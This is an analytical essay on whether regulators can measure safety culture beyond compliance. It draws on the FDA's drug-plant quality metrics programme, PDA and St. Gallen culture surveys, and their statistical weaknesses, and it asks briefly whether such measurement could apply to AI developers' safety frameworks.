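# Can regulators measure safety culture, not just compliance, in AI developers?

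## Compliance, culture and what it means to measure them

Safety culture is the set of shared values, attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. Compliance, by contrast, means meeting the written rules that a regulator can enforce. Nuclear safety experts coined the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and hospitals, oil companies and other hazardous industries later adopted it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects the factories that make drugs for the American market, has spent more than a decade trying to measure the similar concept of quality culture, meaning a drug plant's shared values and habits concerning product quality. Officials who oversee the developers of advanced AI now face much the same problem.

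Two imaginary plants make the same tablet. The specification requires each batch to contain 90 to 110 percent of the labelled amount of active ingredient. At each plant, an analyst tests a sample and gets 91 percent, which passes, but the last dozen batches came out near 100. Both analysts tell their supervisors. At the careful plant, the supervisor keeps the test solution, asks production whether someone weighed an ingredient wrongly, and holds the batch until there is an answer. At the hurried plant, the supervisor replies that the result is within the limits and the truck leaves on Friday. The batch ships, and the next analyst there who gets 91 percent doesn't mention it.

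Both plants can pass an inspection. A result of 89 percent is outside the specification, and federal regulations require the firm to investigate any such result and keep a written record, even if it throws the batch away. For a result that is low but inside the limits, the FDA mostly gives advice. The agency writes in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) that such a result "should also raise a concern", because the plant may have formulated the batch badly and the drug may fall below the limit before its expiry date. A related binding rule requires firms to formulate each batch with the intent to provide at least 100 percent of the labelled amount, but a log entry of "91 percent, pass" is not evidence that anyone broke it.

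Even at 89 percent, much depends on judgement. FDA inspectors have found firms that retested a sample until it passed and then ignored the failures, a practice the agency objects to and calls "testing into compliance". Averaging can also hide a failure. Results of 89, 90 and 91 percent average to a passing 90, although two retests that close to the limit tend to confirm the original failure. Releasing a batch after a failing result can also be legitimate. The FDA describes a batch with a first result of 89.5 percent, seven retests all close to 99, and no fault in the laboratory or on the production line. The quality unit, the department that approves or rejects batches, might reasonably release it. An inspector can check that the plant recorded all this, but whether the people in the quality unit wanted to know what was wrong or wanted a reason to ship is a matter of culture.

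### Good manufacturing practice and the inspector's verdict

The written rules for drug plants, called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), are the legally binding minimum standard for making drugs sold in the United States. They include requirements for raw materials, equipment, training, record-keeping and laboratory tests. They regulate how a plant works because testing the finished drugs can't check quality well enough. A patient cannot see or smell a bad tablet, and the FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* notes that a manufacturer may test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, 2,000 in all, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 90 percent of the time (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90). Under the law, a drug from a plant that breaks the rules counts as "adulterated" even when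 there is nothing wrong with the drug itself.

FDA officials describe these rules as minimum requirements that many manufacturers already exceed. The rules deliberately let each manufacturer decide how to put the necessary controls in place.

After the FDA inspects a drug plant, its investigators may list their observations on a form, and the company generally has 15 business days to respond. The agency then chooses one of three classifications, which its *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* defines. "No action indicated" means that the plant is in an acceptable state of compliance. "Voluntary action indicated" means that inspectors found objectionable conditions but the agency trusts the plant to correct them itself. "Official action indicated" means that the state of compliance is unacceptable. In that case, the FDA may withhold approval of any pending drug application that lists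 the plant, and it will generally change the classification only after reinspecting the plant to confirm that the problems are fixed.

More than 90 percent of inspections end in one of the two acceptable verdicts, so the classification mainly identifies the worst plants and cannot rank the rest. It also goes out of date. Michael Rogers, then the FDA's associate commissioner for regulatory affairs, called inspections "a snapshot in time" in *Inspections Yield Valuable Results, Regardless of Classification*. He also argued that a firm's ability to comply readily is a signal that it takes public health seriously. He is partly right, since a plant that cannot meet the minimum is unlikely to have good habits beyond it. But meeting the minimum is much weaker evidence that a plant has good habits, as the hurried plant shows.

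### Why the FDA wanted more than compliance

The push came from drug shortages. In 2018 a group of senators and representatives asked the FDA to find out why hospitals kept running out of medicines, and the agency convened a task force. In *Drug Shortages* (2019), FDA economists examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. For 62 percent, the shortage followed a supply disruption associated with manufacturing or product quality problems, such as contamination or a broken-down production line. Rising demand accounted for 12 percent, natural disasters for 5 percent and discontinued products for 3 percent, and the cause was unknown for the other 18 percent. Quality issues and manufacturing delays were still the largest category in 2022–2024, at 42 percent of new shortages compared with 32 percent for rising demand, according to FDA specialist Twum (2026) in *An Update on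 CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program*. The two sources use different categories, so the drop from 62 to 42 percent may mean little.

The task force put much of the blame on the market. Hospitals and other buyers could compare prices, but they knew little about how well any given plant managed quality and often could not tell which plant had made a product. A manufacturer that spent money on spare capacity or better equipment therefore got no premium for it, and one that let its plant run down faced no penalty until something broke. *Benchmarking the Quality Practices of Global Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Fellows, Friedli and colleagues, 2022) repeats a description of this problem as the "inability of the market to observe and reward quality".

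The price data fit this explanation for about half of the drugs. Revenue from 86 of them fell by an average of 12.9 percent a year before their shortages began, compared with 3.3 percent for similar drugs that stayed in supply. Prices for the 86 had also been falling, while those of the comparison drugs rose. The other 77 showed no such pattern. The task force recommended a rating that buyers could use, which led to the FDA's quality management maturity programme, in which assessors score how far a plant's practices go beyond the legal minimum.

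The 62 percent figure describes drugs that ran short, so it cannot show how the plants that made them differed in culture from plants that kept producing. A plant with excellent habits can still have a production line fail because a machine is forty years old. Some of the plants were presumably also breaking the rules, and the obvious remedy for those is more compliance. The shortage data do establish that inspection alone was not delivering a reliable supply, and that buyers had no better information to go on.

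### Culture, and what staff say about it

Most later work starts from two definitions from the nuclear industry. *Assessment of the perceived safety culture in the petrochemical industry in Japan* (Çakıt, Olak and colleagues, 2019) quotes both. In one, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a body of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The group intended the idea to be used for assessment from early on, and offered the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as a basis for judging how effective the culture was in specific cases.

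Two years later the British government's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations gave a broader definition. It said that safety culture comes from the values, perceptions, abilities and usual behaviour of individuals and groups, and that it determines how committed an organisation is to managing health and safety and how well it does so. In a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Safety culture*, the committee added that a good safety culture has communication based on mutual trust, a shared sense that safety matters, and confidence that preventive measures work.

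Under the international group's definition, a plant that puts production first has no safety culture, whereas under the British definition every organisation has one, good or bad. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, finds the two words a poor match, because people who study culture try to describe without judging, while safety is inherently a judgement. The British definition suits measurement better because it allows for degrees, but anyone who turns it into a score still has to decide which end of the scale is good.

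Quality culture applies the same idea to drug plants. *CDER's Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program* (FDA, 2023) describes employees who understand how their work affects patients and have the power to escalate problems and start changes. It contrasts plants that only repair failures with those that also spend money on preventing them.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about safety at work at a given moment. Most "culture surveys" measure climate. Bethune, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations*, studied such surveys in 15 English health and care units, most of them general practices, and regard them as really a measure of the local workplace climate.

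Guldenmund explains this with a model from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who pictured culture in layers. The outer layer is artefacts, which a visitor can observe, such as logbooks, posters and the way people behave in meetings. Under them lie espoused values, the principles people profess. At the core are basic assumptions, so widely shared that members of the group no longer notice them. At the hurried plant, the artefact might be a poster that urges staff to speak up, the espoused value "we want to hear about problems", and the basic assumption that whoever delays a shipment had better be right. A questionnaire reaches the middle layer. When workers agree or disagree with an item from the Japanese survey, "If I report a mistake to my supervisor, management supports me", they report an attitude, perhaps sincerely, but they cannot report an assumption they don't know they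 hold. Guldenmund concludes that survey answers are raw material, which an analyst may use with interviews and observation to work out the underlying culture.

He also raises a statistical difficulty. Individual answers contain a lot of random noise, which averages out only in large groups, and the groups that really share a culture are often small. In the English study, 13 people answered each time in a community mental health pharmacy. Twelve rated local leadership positively in the first survey and 8 in the next, a year or more later. Bethune and colleagues could not distinguish this fall of 31 percentage points statistically from chance.

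Climate surveys can still be useful. If most people at a plant say that reporting a mistake gets them into trouble, the regulator has learned something important, though the results are harder to interpret when everyone says the opposite.

### How to judge a measurement

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. In another of the FDA's laboratory examples, tests of one batch give 80, 85 and 105 percent. The average of 90 looks acceptable, but the results vary too much to trust it. Human assessments can vary too. After a 2024 trial of the FDA's maturity ratings, Twum reported that some of the scoring guides needed simplifying because assessors were applying them inconsistently.

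A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later, independently measured outcome. Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* describes a case where this can be tested. Workers on the Norwegian oil and gas installation Snorre Alpha answered a safety culture survey in 2003, and in 2004 the installation had a gas blowout, which two investigations examined. If the survey had predictive validity, the 2003 answers should have shown the weaknesses that the investigators later found. This is only one case. Across many studies, Guldenmund puts the correlation between safety climate and safety performance at about 0.20 at best. Squaring that gives 0.04, so climate scores would account for at most about 4 percent of the variation in performance. A correlation that small may interest a researcher studying a thousand workplaces, but it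 is a weak basis for singling out one of them.

Correlations can also come out too high. Common-method bias is a correlation that arises, or grows, because the same people supplied both measures in the same way. The Japanese study runs this risk because Çakıt and colleagues used one questionnaire to ask 883 petrochemical workers about their company's safety culture, their own errors and their attitudes to breaking rules. Suppose each worker's rating of the culture is *c* + *m*, where *c* is the actual culture and *m* is the worker's general tendency to give favourable answers, and their rating of their own conduct is *b* + *m*, where *b* is their actual conduct. Even if *c*, *b* and *m* are unrelated, the two ratings will correlate because both include *m*. Some workers may have given favourable answers out of caution, since safety managers handed out the questionnaire and the companies passed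 on the answers, although the survey was anonymous. Accident records or observers' notes would have made a better second measure.

The last distinction is between lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as recalls or injuries. Leading indicators are meant to give warning beforehand. A common example is reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Lagging indicators are hard to dispute, but they arrive late, and serious accidents are rare enough that a bad plant can go years without one. Leading indicators are available earlier but are ambiguous. If the careful plant logs thirty unusual results in a year and the hurried plant logs two, the careful plant may have the worse process, or its staff may just be more willing to report them.

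### The question for AI developers

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. An inspector can check that a framework exists and that the company followed it, much as the FDA checks a plant's investigation records, and European Union rules on AI already cover part of this. But suppose a tester sees a new model score just under the framework's limit on a test where earlier models scored far below it. The framework doesn't require any action, so it is up to the tester to raise the result and up to a manager with a launch date to hold the launch and find out why. The question is whether anyone can measure how likely those people are to speak up and act before an accident happens. Different assessors would have to agree on the score, and it would have to predict how the company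 will behave.

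## Plant data: the FDA's quality metrics programme

Manufacturing rules already require drug plants to keep records of rejected batches, failed tests and complaints, so a regulator could collect and compare those numbers as well as inspecting plants. Congress made this possible with the FDA Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, which let the FDA demand records from a plant "in advance of or in lieu of" an inspection. The act also required the FDA to schedule inspections by risk, where previously it had to inspect certain domestic plants at least once every two years. The FDA therefore needed a way to tell which plants were risky.

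In a draft guidance, *Request for Quality Metrics* (2015), the FDA proposed that manufacturers submit a year's figures for each product, broken down by quarter and by plant. The agency might inspect plants with good figures less often. A plant that sent nothing could expect an earlier inspection, and the FDA could treat its drugs as adulterated. The agency also hoped to use the figures to predict shortages. It did not intend to publish them, so hospital buyers would have known no more about quality than before.

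### The formulas

The draft contained four required metrics. A "lot" here is a batch, or an identified part of one.

- Lot acceptance rate = 1 − (lots rejected for failing a specification ÷ lots attempted)
- Product quality complaint rate = complaints received ÷ lots released
- Invalidated out-of-specification rate = (failing results invalidated ÷ all failing results) ÷ tests performed
- Annual review on-time rate = yearly product reviews finished within 30 days of the due date ÷ products made

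A laboratory "invalidates" a failing result when it decides that the failure came from an error in the test, not a defect in the drug. The FDA meant the rate of invalidated results to show how robust a plant's laboratory was, and the lot acceptance rate to show the same for its production process. FDA slides from 2016 called complaints the "Voice of the Patient/Customer".

Some of these formulas give odd results. A laboratory that runs 10,000 tests, gets 20 failing results and invalidates 10 of them scores 10/20/10,000, or 0.00005. A laboratory with identical habits but twice the work (20,000 tests, 40 failures, 20 invalidated) scores 0.000025, so it looks twice as good only because it is bigger. The complaint rate depends on lot size, so a plant that makes tablets in lots of two million will get more complaints per lot than one that makes them in lots of a hundred thousand, even if the tablets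 are equally good. The lot acceptance rate counts lots still under investigation as accepted, because nobody has rejected them yet. A plant that starts 100 lots, rejects 2 and has 8 under investigation scores 98 percent.

The FDA fixed some of this in a revised draft, *Submission of Quality Metrics Data* (2016). It redefined the lot acceptance rate as accepted lots divided by lots started, which would give the same plant a rate of 90 percent. It also changed the complaint rate to complaints per dosage unit distributed, according to PharmTech's *FDA Revises Quality Metrics Guidance for Comment*. A more basic problem remains in both versions, because a plant can always raise its acceptance rate by releasing a doubtful lot.

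### One rate, two laboratories

Suppose the careful plant and the hurried plant from the earlier example make the same number of lots and each run 10,000 tests a year. Each plant gets 20 failing results, all on different lots. It invalidates 10 of those results and rejects the lots that produced the other 10.

The careful plant has an old instrument with a leaking seal. Ten times in the year, an analyst gets a failing result, finds the leak, records it and repeats the test properly. The lot passes because the tablets were fine all along. At the hurried plant, the instruments work but some of the tablets are weak. Ten times in the year, the supervisor writes "probable analyst error", has someone retest until a sample passes, and ships the lot. The hurried plant's other ten failing results are too far outside the limits for anyone to explain away.

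The hurried plant has sold ten bad lots, but both plants score 0.00005 on the FDA's formula. A better denominator doesn't help, because they also tie if the FDA counts invalidated results as a share of failing results (50 percent each) or per thousand tests (one each). Their lot acceptance rates are equal too. Complaints may not distinguish them either, since patients are unlikely to notice the bad lots.

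It has also broken an FDA rule, which allows a laboratory to invalidate a result only if someone has observed and documented a fault in the test that could reasonably have caused the result. An inspector who read the ten files at each plant would probably see the difference in an afternoon. But the FDA wanted the metric partly to decide where to send inspectors, and the two plants look the same on that metric.

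Publicity about the metric could make things worse. The careful plant can lower its rate by replacing the seal, but the hurried plant can lower its rate by telling analysts to abandon any test run that seems likely to fail, before there is a result to record.

### The industry's trial

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), a professional society for people who work in drug manufacturing, ran its own trial of quality metrics in two waves. The consultancy McKinsey collected the data, and ISPE saw only aggregates. ISPE's *Quality Metrics Initiative* (2015) covers the first wave, in which 44 sites from 18 companies supplied a year of past records and three months of new ones. At 37 of the sites, 10,300 employees also answered a 15-question survey on quality culture. ISPE's *Quality Metrics Pilot Program Wave 2* (2016) covers the second wave, which involved 21 companies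 and brought the combined total to 83 sites from 28 companies.

ISPE redesigned the second wave to test three of the FDA's four required metrics. It left out the annual review rate because most sites in the first wave had reported 100 percent, so the rate was useless for telling them apart.

The companies volunteered, most of them were large, and every site in the first wave was in good standing on quality. The trial was therefore better suited to measuring the burden of collecting the metrics than to testing whether they identify bad plants.

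Even agreeing on what to count was hard. During the first wave, ISPE had to send participants a weekly list of clarifications, and much of the confusion was about lots. If a plant divides one lot of tablets into three for packaging and gives each a new number, it has attempted four lots under the FDA's definition as ISPE applied it, while a plant that numbers only the packaged lots has attempted three. If each plant does this 1,000 times a year and rejects 12 packaged lots, their acceptance rates are 99.7 percent (12 rejections out of 4,000) and 99.6 percent (12 out of 3,000). Among 38 sites in the second wave, the best quarter had rates above 99.94 percent and the worst quarter had rates below 99.62 percent, so a plant could leave the worst quarter by changing how it numbers its lots.

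The FDA had estimated that each product report would take 10.6 hours a year. ISPE's participants spent an average of 21.4 hours on one reporting period, including 9.1 hours clarifying definitions and reviewing data. ISPE extrapolated this to 29.6 hours a year with quarterly figures. At that rate, the 63,000 reports the FDA expected would take about 1.9 million hours a year, compared with the agency's estimate of just under 670,000.

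These are large numbers, but spread evenly across the roughly 13,000 registered drug establishments, ISPE's figure is about 144 hours each, or less than four weeks of one person's time. The work would not have been spread evenly, though. One company spent 69.5 hours per product on guidance and coordination alone, and sites that made over-the-counter medicines needed 60 percent more time than the others. ISPE thinks its estimate is too low, because over 60 percent of the products in the trial involved only one site each, while the FDA expected most products to involve five to ten. The estimate could also be too high, because the companies that logged the hours were the ones that would have to do the work. ISPE also calculated that collecting the data mostly by site, with its own definitions, would reduce the collection time from about 1.3 million hours to 0.4 million.

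### What correlated with what

None of the three metrics, when calculated the FDA's way, had a statistically significant relationship with outcomes outside the plant, such as recalls, or with any of ISPE's indicators of culture. The lot acceptance rate was related to some other internal measures. For example, sites with higher rates had fewer recurring deviations (repeated departures from normal procedure).

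The results looked better with different denominators, and each of the three metrics correlated with at least one culture indicator. At 15 sites that made solid products such as tablets, complaints per million packs correlated with the share of maintenance planned in advance (R², the share of variation accounted for, was 46 percent). In another group of 15 sites, invalidated results per thousand tests correlated with the share of deviations for which the site never found a cause (R² = 41 percent).

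The most promising measure was the rate of recurring deviations, which the FDA had not proposed. It correlated with recalls at 17 solid-product sites (R² = 48 percent), and ISPE had found the same relationship in the first wave. Sites where staff rated leadership more highly in the culture survey also had fewer recurring deviations. The median site with more than one recall a year had failed to explain 10 percent of its deviations, compared with 2 percent for the median site with no recalls.

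This is plausible, because when the same thing keeps going wrong at a plant, people there are patching problems without fixing their causes, which is close to what a poor quality culture means. But participants found recurrence hard to define. Somebody at the plant has to decide whether this month's blocked nozzle is the same deviation as last month's, and staff who want a low rate can count the two as different.

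Some of ISPE's significant results may also be due to chance. Its overview covers 21 measures in three groups: outcomes outside the plant, outcomes inside it, and culture indicators. Comparing every measure with every measure in the other two groups takes 143 tests. ISPE counted a relationship as significant if it had less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, so about seven of the 143 would pass even if none of the measures were related. ISPE also looked for relationships within subgroups of similar plants, which makes chance findings more likely. One relationship from the first wave, between lot acceptance and critical complaints, disappeared in the second. The null results for the FDA's formulas aren't conclusive either, because a study of fifteen or twenty plants can easily miss a modest relationship.

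ISPE then compared the metrics with warning letters, inspectors' observations and serious recalls. The results were inconclusive, though the invalidated-result rate seemed to follow the expected trend. At two sites, the metrics did not match the compliance history. One had a record of two or three years of serious compliance problems, yet was in the best quarter of sites for both lot acceptance and invalidated results. The other had a clean history but was in the worst quarter for both, and then had serious compliance trouble in late 2015. The second site's metrics might have been a warning, but the first site's might have led to fewer inspections. Participants reported only two shortages, and neither affected site thought any of the metrics had helped to predict them.

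### The culture metrics

Two of the optional metrics in the 2015 draft were explicitly about culture. For the one on senior management, a plant would state whether the head of the quality unit, the head of operations, both or neither had reviewed and approved each product's annual review. For the other, it would report the percentage of its corrective actions that involved retraining staff. The FDA had observed that weaker plants often respond to a problem only by repeating training that the employee has already had, while stronger ones consider redesigning the process. (A third optional metric asked how plants track whether a process's normal variation fits within its specifications, which is more a matter of engineering.)

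The retraining metric rests on a good observation, that retraining an analyst who misread a dial does not make the dial easier to read. But ISPE found no direct relationship between retraining and the FDA's other metrics. In a combined analysis with staff turnover, more retraining went with slightly *higher* lot acceptance, the opposite of what the FDA's reasoning would suggest. The management metric failed for a simpler reason. The head of quality had signed off the annual review for more than 90 percent of the products, usually together with the head of operations, but a signature does not show whether the signer read the review or acted on it.

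The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported that by November 2016 the FDA had cut its list from four required and three optional metrics to three, dropping both culture metrics. The FDA gave no specific reason when it later described the change, but it had already admitted in the 2015 draft that managers' commitment may be difficult to compare objectively between companies. ISPE had also advised the FDA to defer all the optional metrics.

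ISPE had run into the same difficulty. At the start of its first wave, it planned to explore a numerical index of quality culture, but it came to think that central reporting of a standardised culture assessment was not desirable. After the second wave, it concluded that determining culture from simple metrics like the FDA's was "extremely difficult and may be not possible". Drug companies had an obvious interest in that conclusion, since it spared them from being scored, but the evidence for it is fairly good. The measures that showed some connection with culture took more judgement to define, while the easy ones, like signatures and punctual reviews, gave nearly the same results everywhere.

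### Objections and retreat

Drug makers' trade groups said they supported the programme but wanted clarity and a phased start, according to *Industry Calls for Clarity, Phased Approach for Quality Metrics* (Mezher, 2015). ISPE asked for three metrics and a voluntary learning period in its *Response to FDA Federal Register Notice on Quality Metrics* (2015). Others questioned whether the 2012 act gave the FDA the authority to collect such data. The agency reasoned that a request for metrics counted as a request for records "in advance of" an inspection.

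The consultant Kieffer (2015) argued in *Quality Culture and its Measurement* that rejected batches, failed tests and complaints are lagging indicators that do not address the root causes of failure, which more often than not lie in the culture.

After its first wave, ISPE warned that nobody should act for or against a plant on metrics alone, without understanding the company behind them. The FDA agreed in principle, noting that a plant that installs more sensitive sensors may catch more failing results for a while, so its numbers will get worse even as its drugs get safer. The agency considered letting plants attach an explanation of up to 100 words to each figure, but said it would probably be unable to read them all.

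In its 2016 revision, the FDA relaxed its plans by making the first phase voluntary and letting companies report by site. It would even accept data "inconsistent with the metrics and definitions" in its own draft, although it would leave companies that submitted such data off its list of participants, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Draft Quality Metrics Guidance, Version 2.0* (2016). Accepting such data eased the burden on companies but defeated much of the purpose of having definitions. The agency still intended to make reporting mandatory later, through formal rulemaking. ISPE welcomed the changes, but many in the industry still objected to the cost, and commenters asked what use the data would be.

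Bernasconi, Friedli and Calnan point out in *Shaping the Future of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Quality* that the FDA had published no scientific evidence for choosing these three metrics. The agency did not fund researchers at the University of St. Gallen to look for such evidence until 2016.

In June 2018 the FDA announced two pilots, both open only to plants that already had a metrics programme. In the site visit pilot, FDA staff toured 14 plants around the world to see how managers collected and used the numbers. Some plants prepared case studies to show where their definitions differed from the FDA's. In the feedback pilot, companies presented their programmes and could try the FDA's portal for submitting data, while agency staff demonstrated how they planned to analyse it.

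The FDA (2022) concluded from these meetings that different parts of the industry prefer different metrics because their operations differ, and that a combination sometimes works better than a single number. It also concluded that a metric should be able to influence decisions about improving a process or investing in equipment. According to a summary published with the Pink Sheet's *Pilot Aims To Help Manufacturers Measure Quality Culture*, participants advised against both the proposed lot acceptance rate and the proposed invalidated-result rate, and an FDA official conceded that some of the metrics were "not the best".

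In March 2022 the FDA asked for comments on a looser design. The agency would name four areas (manufacturing performance, laboratory performance, supply chain robustness and the effectiveness of the quality system), and each plant would choose its own metrics within them. This deals with the objection that one definition can't fit every plant. But Bernasconi and colleagues note that it also makes plants much harder to compare. A plant that chooses its own metric will also be tempted to pick one that makes it look good. A manager can learn a lot from a metric that only her plant uses because she knows the circumstances behind it, but a regulator with thousands of plants to rank can't.

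In 2015 the FDA planned to make reporting compulsory, but it never did. In February 2026, the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *FDA Announces Third Year of Voluntary Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Prototype Assessment* that the metrics programme had "ultimately evolved into" the voluntary quality management maturity programme.

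## Staff surveys: measuring quality culture in drug plants

In mid-2014, while the FDA worked on its formulas, the Parenteral Drug Association (PDA), a nonprofit association of drug manufacturing specialists, sent out an anonymous survey asking people in the industry what they saw at work. The PDA's metrics task force thought plant figures mean little without some knowledge of the culture that shapes them. Patel, Baker and colleagues (2015) analysed the survey in *Quality Culture Survey Report*.

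The survey asked about behaviours and attributes. A behaviour is something people do, such as speaking up about a problem, and an outsider usually has to be there to see it. An attribute is a programme or system that an auditor can verify, such as preventive maintenance or a procedure for handling complaints. The association identified 42 behaviours and 55 attributes (Schniepp, 2020, *Development of a Standard for Assessing and Improving Quality Culture*). Each "yes" earned one point, so everyone who finished the survey had a behaviour score and an attribute score (which the association calls a "maturity" score).

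The task force reasoned that culture shows in how people behave, but that behaviour is hard to audit. It hoped inspectors could instead check attributes, which are easy to audit, and infer the culture from them. This would work if plants with more of the attributes also had better behaviour.

### Who answered

PDA first sent the survey to members who worked in quality, and about 80 percent of respondents came from quality assurance or quality control. Few replies therefore came from people who run the machines.

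Of the 325 people who started the survey, excluding consultants and those who gave no job function, 137 finished it. Another 136 answered only the questions about their job and site, and 52 stopped after the questions on behaviour. PDA also invited 100 executives to take a separate version, and 40 completed it.

Patel and colleagues compared how often people on six continents gave up on the survey. The rates did not differ across four of them, which the team took as a sign that everyone understood the questions. That doesn't follow, since people can answer a question they have misread. Staff at badly run plants may also have given up more often, and a comparison of continents can't rule that out.

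The survey also counted individuals rather than plants. Culture is supposed to be something colleagues share, but because the replies were anonymous, nobody would have known if two people at the same plant had given opposite answers.

### From attributes to culture

Attribute scores accounted for 34 percent of the variation in behaviour scores (R² = 0.34, a correlation of about 0.58). Patel and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that treats 25 percent as a large effect in a behavioural study, but a correlation of this size is less useful for judging a single plant. If behaviour scores typically differ from the average by 8 points, an inspector who knows a plant's attribute score can reduce the typical error to about 6.5 points (8 × √0.66).

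Even that may be too generous. The great advantage of attributes is that an auditor can check them, but nobody did so for this survey. The same person ticked "yes" or "no" for both attributes and behaviours, which is the common-method problem again. If 30 percent of the variation in each score comes from some people being more inclined to tick "yes", that alone adds 0.30 to the correlation, about half of what the survey found.

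Some of the questions also overlapped. One behaviour was timely feedback and coaching, and one attribute was having clear performance criteria for feedback and coaching. Anyone with a good coach is likely to tick both. The survey counted an incentive programme that supports a strong quality culture as a behaviour, though it looks more like an attribute.

It is also unclear that behaviour is so hard to audit, since the hurried plant's investigation files reveal how its supervisor behaves. And some attributes are harder to verify than they seem. An auditor can confirm that managers have told staff that quality is everyone's responsibility, but it is harder to confirm that staff believed them. Patel and colleagues themselves concluded that the attributes were "not very amenable to meaningful measurement", and recommended a standardised on-site assessment over a direct culture metric.

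The argument also has a logical gap. Schniepp's slides present it as a chain of equals signs: attributes equal behaviours, behaviours equal culture, so attributes equal culture. But correlations don't always carry over from one link to the next. Even if both links are positive, attributes are certain to correlate positively with culture only if the two R² values add up to more than 1. The R² between attributes and behaviours is 0.34, so behaviours would have to account for more than 66 percent of the variation in culture.

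If behaviours accounted for 49 percent of the variation in culture, a correlation of 0.7, the correlation between attributes and culture could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.99. If attributes were connected to culture only through behaviour, that correlation would be 0.58 × 0.7, or about 0.41, and attributes would account for 17 percent of the variation in culture. The real figure is unknown because nobody measured culture separately from behaviour.

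### Five stand-ins, chosen by vote

Patel and colleagues then used a regression to find which attributes were associated with higher behaviour scores, and ten were statistically significant at the usual threshold. Chance alone would produce one or two positive results among 55 unrelated attributes, so most of the ten probably reflect real associations. However, 137 complete replies are not many for separating the effects of so many attributes.

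One of the ten was taking part in conferences to stay current. PDA runs conferences, and it had recruited the respondents from its own members. At one of these conferences, in December 2014, about 225 people voted for the attributes they considered most important. To their credit, they did not choose conferences. Their top five were:

- Managers tell staff that quality is everyone's responsibility.
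- The site has formal objectives and targets for improving quality.
- Staff get feedback and coaching based on clear performance criteria.
- At least half of all-hands meetings, which the whole staff attends, include quality topics.
- The site collects metrics on preventing errors.

The five are therefore partly a statistical finding and partly the opinion of people at the conference. Patel and colleagues noticed that lively debate seemed to sway people, and that breakout groups reached different results. Scores based on the conference's five favourite behaviours and five favourite attributes correlated about as strongly as the full scores did (R² = 0.36).

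The hurried plant could acquire most of these attributes in a week, even if the supervisor still wanted the truck to leave on Friday. Its manager could add a slide about quality to the monthly meeting, put a line about everyone's responsibility in the newsletter, and set a target of 10 percent fewer deviations. The target may even do harm, because the easiest way to meet it is to report fewer deviations.

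The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether talking about quality at meetings makes people behave better. If it does, a plant that talks about quality only to raise its score will still improve a little. But managers who already care about quality may both talk about it and hold back doubtful batches. In that case, the talk is informative only while nobody is rewarded for it.

Schniepp's lessons from the association's work on metrics include the warning that "focusing on a metric can compromise its utility". Pharma Manufacturing's *Do You Have a Quality Culture?* (2017), by three authors from McKinsey, gives an example. If a company treats preventive maintenance as a sign of a good culture, its operators may do more and more of it, needed or not, until it no longer indicates anything about the culture. The article still recommends that companies measure culture, but to help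 them improve and not as a basis for rewards. McKinsey has a commercial interest in this advice, since it runs culture surveys for drug companies, but the distinction between the two uses is sensible. It is hard for a regulator to maintain, because companies will care about any score that affects how often they get inspected.

### The St. Gallen replication

In 2017, researchers at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland repeated the test using data from 326 plants in the university's large benchmarking database of drug plants. They found an R² of 0.66, about twice the original figure. *The Impact of Quality Culture on Operational Performance* (Friedli, Buess and colleagues, 2018) reports the replication and also compares the culture of plants with good and bad delivery records.

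The researchers had to sort the database's 114 "enablers" themselves, because it was not built to measure culture. Enablers are tools, methods and efforts that are supposed to improve a plant. Friedli, Köhler and Buess explain in *Cultural Excellence as the Foundation* that the team assigned 26 of them to behaviour and 36 to maturity, and left out the other 52. For example, having tools for continuous improvement counted as maturity, while shop-floor employees actively driving suggestion programmes counted as behaviour. Each plant's behaviour and maturity scores were its average ratings on the corresponding items.

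This improves on the original survey in some ways. It covers far more plants, compares them with each other, and rates how thoroughly a plant has adopted something, whereas the PDA survey recorded only whether it had. Averaging over dozens of graded items also removes some random noise, which is one legitimate reason for a higher correlation.

The two scores may also be correlated because both come from the same self-assessment, in which plants rate their own enablers on a five-point scale. An R² of 0.66 is a correlation of 0.81, which is about what one might expect if both sets of items mostly measured how favorably a plant tends to rate itself. Replication on new data shows that the PDA result was not a fluke, but it can't remove a bias that both studies share. The research teams also overlapped, since two of the six people who wrote up the replication had worked on the original report.

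### Executives and everyone else

Executives reported more good behaviours than other staff did. The difference in total behaviour scores had a p-value of 0.011, which means that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time if the two groups had the same average. Patel and colleagues also compared the groups on each category of behaviour. The clearest gap was in "cross-functional vision", roughly how well departments work together, but its p-value of 0.07 missed the report's own threshold of 0.05. There is therefore reasonable evidence of an overall gap but only weak evidence about which categories account for it. This can happen when small differences in several categories add up to a clear difference in the total.

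Executives and other staff hardly differed in their attribute scores (p = 0.952). They agreed about which programmes existed but disagreed about how people behaved. If executives were just more inclined to tick "yes", they should have scored higher on both measures. The result also weakens the case for using attributes as a stand-in for behaviour, because two groups with nearly the same average attribute score had different behaviour scores.

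The comparison was not quite fair, though, because PDA asked executives about their whole organisation and everyone else about their own site. The non-executives were also mostly quality staff, who may notice more faults because their job is to look for them.

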